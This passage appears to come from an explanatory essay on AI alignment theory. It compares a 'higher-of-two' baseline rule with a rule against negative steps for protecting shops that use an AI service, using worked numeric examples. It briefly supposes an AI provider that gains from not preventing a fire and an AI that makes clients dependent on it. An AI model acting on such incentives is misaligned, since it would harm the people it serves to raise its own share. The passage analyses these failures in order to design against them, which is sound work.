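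With the never-acted fallback, B would receive 18 after the same expense, so it would gladly share the cost. The difference arises because B's share is d_B + (V − d_A − d_B)/2, which stays the same when help raises V and d_A by the same amount. A provider that earned a percentage of the surplus would also have no reason to prevent the fire, because the surplus would be 8 with the fire and 6 without it.

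The shops can restore the motive to help by agreeing on a price in advance. If A had promised 4 of the 10 it saves in the first year, both shops would gain from the rescue. Without such an agreement, the rule is likely to discourage the help that makes principals more independent.

### An estimate that gets worse with age

The never-acted value is hard to estimate even in the first year, and Armstrong and Levinstein observe that the differences between a world with an AI and one without it compound over time. Suppose we know only that A's income would have grown by between 0.5 and 1.5 a year. Its never-acted income is then between 11.5 and 14.5 in year 4, and between 15 and 25 in year 11. By year 11, the amount in dispute could exceed what the AI adds.

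Taking the higher of two values also turns uncertainty into a bias in A's favor. Suppose A's stop-now value and true never-acted value are both 12, but estimates of the never-acted value come out at 9 or 15 with equal probability. The fallback is then 12 half the time and 15 otherwise, which averages 13.5. Only the high estimates affect A's share, and they raise it, so A benefits from vague records. An agreed schedule, corrected only for events such as B's expansion, would remove much of this advantage.

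### Compared with the rule against negative steps

Under the rule that forbids negative steps, the sum of what A has already received and what it could earn alone from now on must never fall. In the four-year dependence example, both this rule and the higher-of-two rule guarantee A a total of 46. The higher-of-two rule requires at least 10, 11, 12 and 13 in years 1 to 4, while the step rule requires 19, 13, 9 and 5. Only the step rule protects A if the service ends early. If the AI stops after year 2, A can earn 14 alone in the remaining years, which brings its total to 21 + 14 = 35 under the higher-of-two rule and 32 + 14 = 46 under the step rule.

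The step rule also covers losses that follow a gain. Suppose that after the rescue A could earn 12 alone in the first year, but reliance on the AI reduces this to 10 in the second year and 8 in the third. Without the AI, A would have earned 2, 6 and 12. The higher-of-two floors are 12, 10 and 12, a total of 34. The step rule guarantees 36, the highest total A has reached. It also counts a benefit and the charge for it in the same step, so the AI can charge for the rescue immediately, which leaves B with more reason to support it.

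The higher-of-two rule allows some temporary risks that the step rule rejects. It allows the plan that pays A 14 every year, because 14 exceeds each year's floor. The step rule rejects that plan because A would be 5 short if the AI stopped after the first year. The higher-of-two rule also allows the AI to begin moving A's stock records, as long as A's income does not fall during the move. The step rule can allow both plans if a deposit covers any shortfall from the AI stopping early. With that deposit, the step rule is the better choice for a principal who may want to leave, while the higher-of-two rule may be enough for one who can rely on the service continuing.

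Both rules use the never-acted estimate, the step rule as its opening forecast and the higher-of-two rule every year. A restart could keep the estimate from growing vaguer, provided the shops choose the right moment. They could agree to restart A's baseline only after A has run its business without the AI for a trial period and earned at least its current never-acted estimate. The restart would then lock in no measured loss of income, and A's gains would become part of the new starting point. If A fails the trial, the old baseline stays, and the provider knows how much training it still owes.
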